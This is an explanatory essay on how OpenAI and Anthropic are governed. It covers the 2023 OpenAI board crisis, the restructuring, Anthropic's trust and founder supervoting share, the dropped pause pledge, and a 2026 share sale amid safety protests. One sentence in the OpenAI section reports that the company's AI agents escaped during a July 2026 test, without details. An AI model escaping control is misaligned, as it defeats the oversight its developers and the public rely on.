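Unlike ordinary shareholders, OpenAI's investors could not elect its directors in 2023. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The non-profit's directors kept full control and chose their own successors. The company capped investors' profits and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*).

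On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Concern about safety was apparently part of the reason. Microsoft, which owned 49 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. When an executive protested that the directors could not let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

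Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. The directors gave in on 22 November. Altman returned, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Fried and Reiter argue that directors whom investors cannot remove may harm investors and defeat their own purpose. One of their examples is OpenAI, where Altman stayed despite the board's attempt to remove him, and some researchers known for their caution later left. The other is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent directors tried in 2021 to end its sales in Israel. Unilever, its owner, responded by giving the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

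Two cases are not much evidence, and OpenAI only partly fits the argument. Its directors did not have to worry about investors' votes, but they lost within five days because they needed the staff and could not stop Microsoft from hiring them away.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making the non-profit that controlled it an ordinary shareholder. It also wanted to remove the profit cap, partly because SoftBank had apparently made new funding depend on this. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the non-profit, insisted that it keep control. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with no profit cap, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint every director.

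When deciding safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must now consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". A foundation committee can stop the company from releasing a model. These rules are probably stronger than shareholders would have asked for, and OpenAI accepted them because it had started as a charity that state officials could regulate. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the committee's powers did not prevent OpenAI's agents from escaping during a test in July 2026.

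### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI largely because they did not trust its leaders on safety, designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a safeguard. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and it elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its designers called it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They allowed a large majority of shareholders to override the trustees, and the required majority grows over time.

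Anthropic did not publish the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter considered the override useful because it limits how much the trustees can harm investors, though they accepted that it also makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

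The share sale greatly strengthened the founders' position. A company owned by the seven of them now holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. The share brings no profits, and the founders lose it if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

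NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Outside investors therefore cannot remove the trustees by themselves. Mowshowitz and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, think the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders effectively choose three |
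| What outside investors can do | Remove up to a third of the directors in a year, if two-thirds of the shares outside the foundation agree | Very little, unless the founders are divided |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected and the public purpose |
| Who can enforce that duty | State attorneys general | Mainly shareholders, in court |

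The founders' votes keep shareholders from controlling Anthropic, which makes the company safer if shareholders would have pressed for faster releases, but less safe if they would have worried about accidents. Boeing's shareholders set a discouraging precedent by bidding the share price up to a record between the two crashes. Anthropic's shareholders can still sue, as Boeing's did, but they cannot vote out a careless board.

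The founders and staff also have their own financial reasons to hurry. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion at the time of the sale, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion. Safety at Anthropic now depends heavily on the judgement of seven people, who can ignore investors' fears as easily as their impatience.

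Investors have had little reason to insist on voting rights. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed slightly. Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, whether or not investors ask for one. Boeing's experience suggests that such a committee would help directors learn of dangers but would not prevent every failure.

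### The events of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause alone. Anthropic argues that one company's pause achieves little if rivals carry on, and Mowshowitz finds the same view in the prospectus. Critics thought the company gave up its most important promise once it became expensive to keep. Anthropic had no public shareholders yet, so the stock market cannot have forced the decision, but private investors and competition may have contributed. Neither the trust nor the company's status as a public benefit corporation prevented the change.

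In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that the company was behaving recklessly, and public alarm about AI grew quickly. Some people on social media suggested that Anthropic might postpone its share sale. On 14 September Primack reported that the sale would probably still go ahead in 2026, because investors were as eager as before and the company needed the money.

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. On the day of the sale, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside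 the company's headquarters. At the stock exchange, Amodei promised to pace the company's work on its AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are ...".

Investors still bought a record amount, even though Anthropic had published a long list of dangers, a researcher had left over safety, and many experts had publicly criticized the company. None of this limited its funding enough to slow it down. Some investors may have thought Anthropic safer than its rivals, and it might have raised even more without the controversy.

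Eleven days after the sale, Anthropic announced a training delay, which was more than Mowshowitz had expected it to do on its own. The founders had enough votes to prevent other shareholders from blocking the delay. But the shares rose on the morning of the announcement, so the founders have not yet had to choose between delaying training and protecting the share price.
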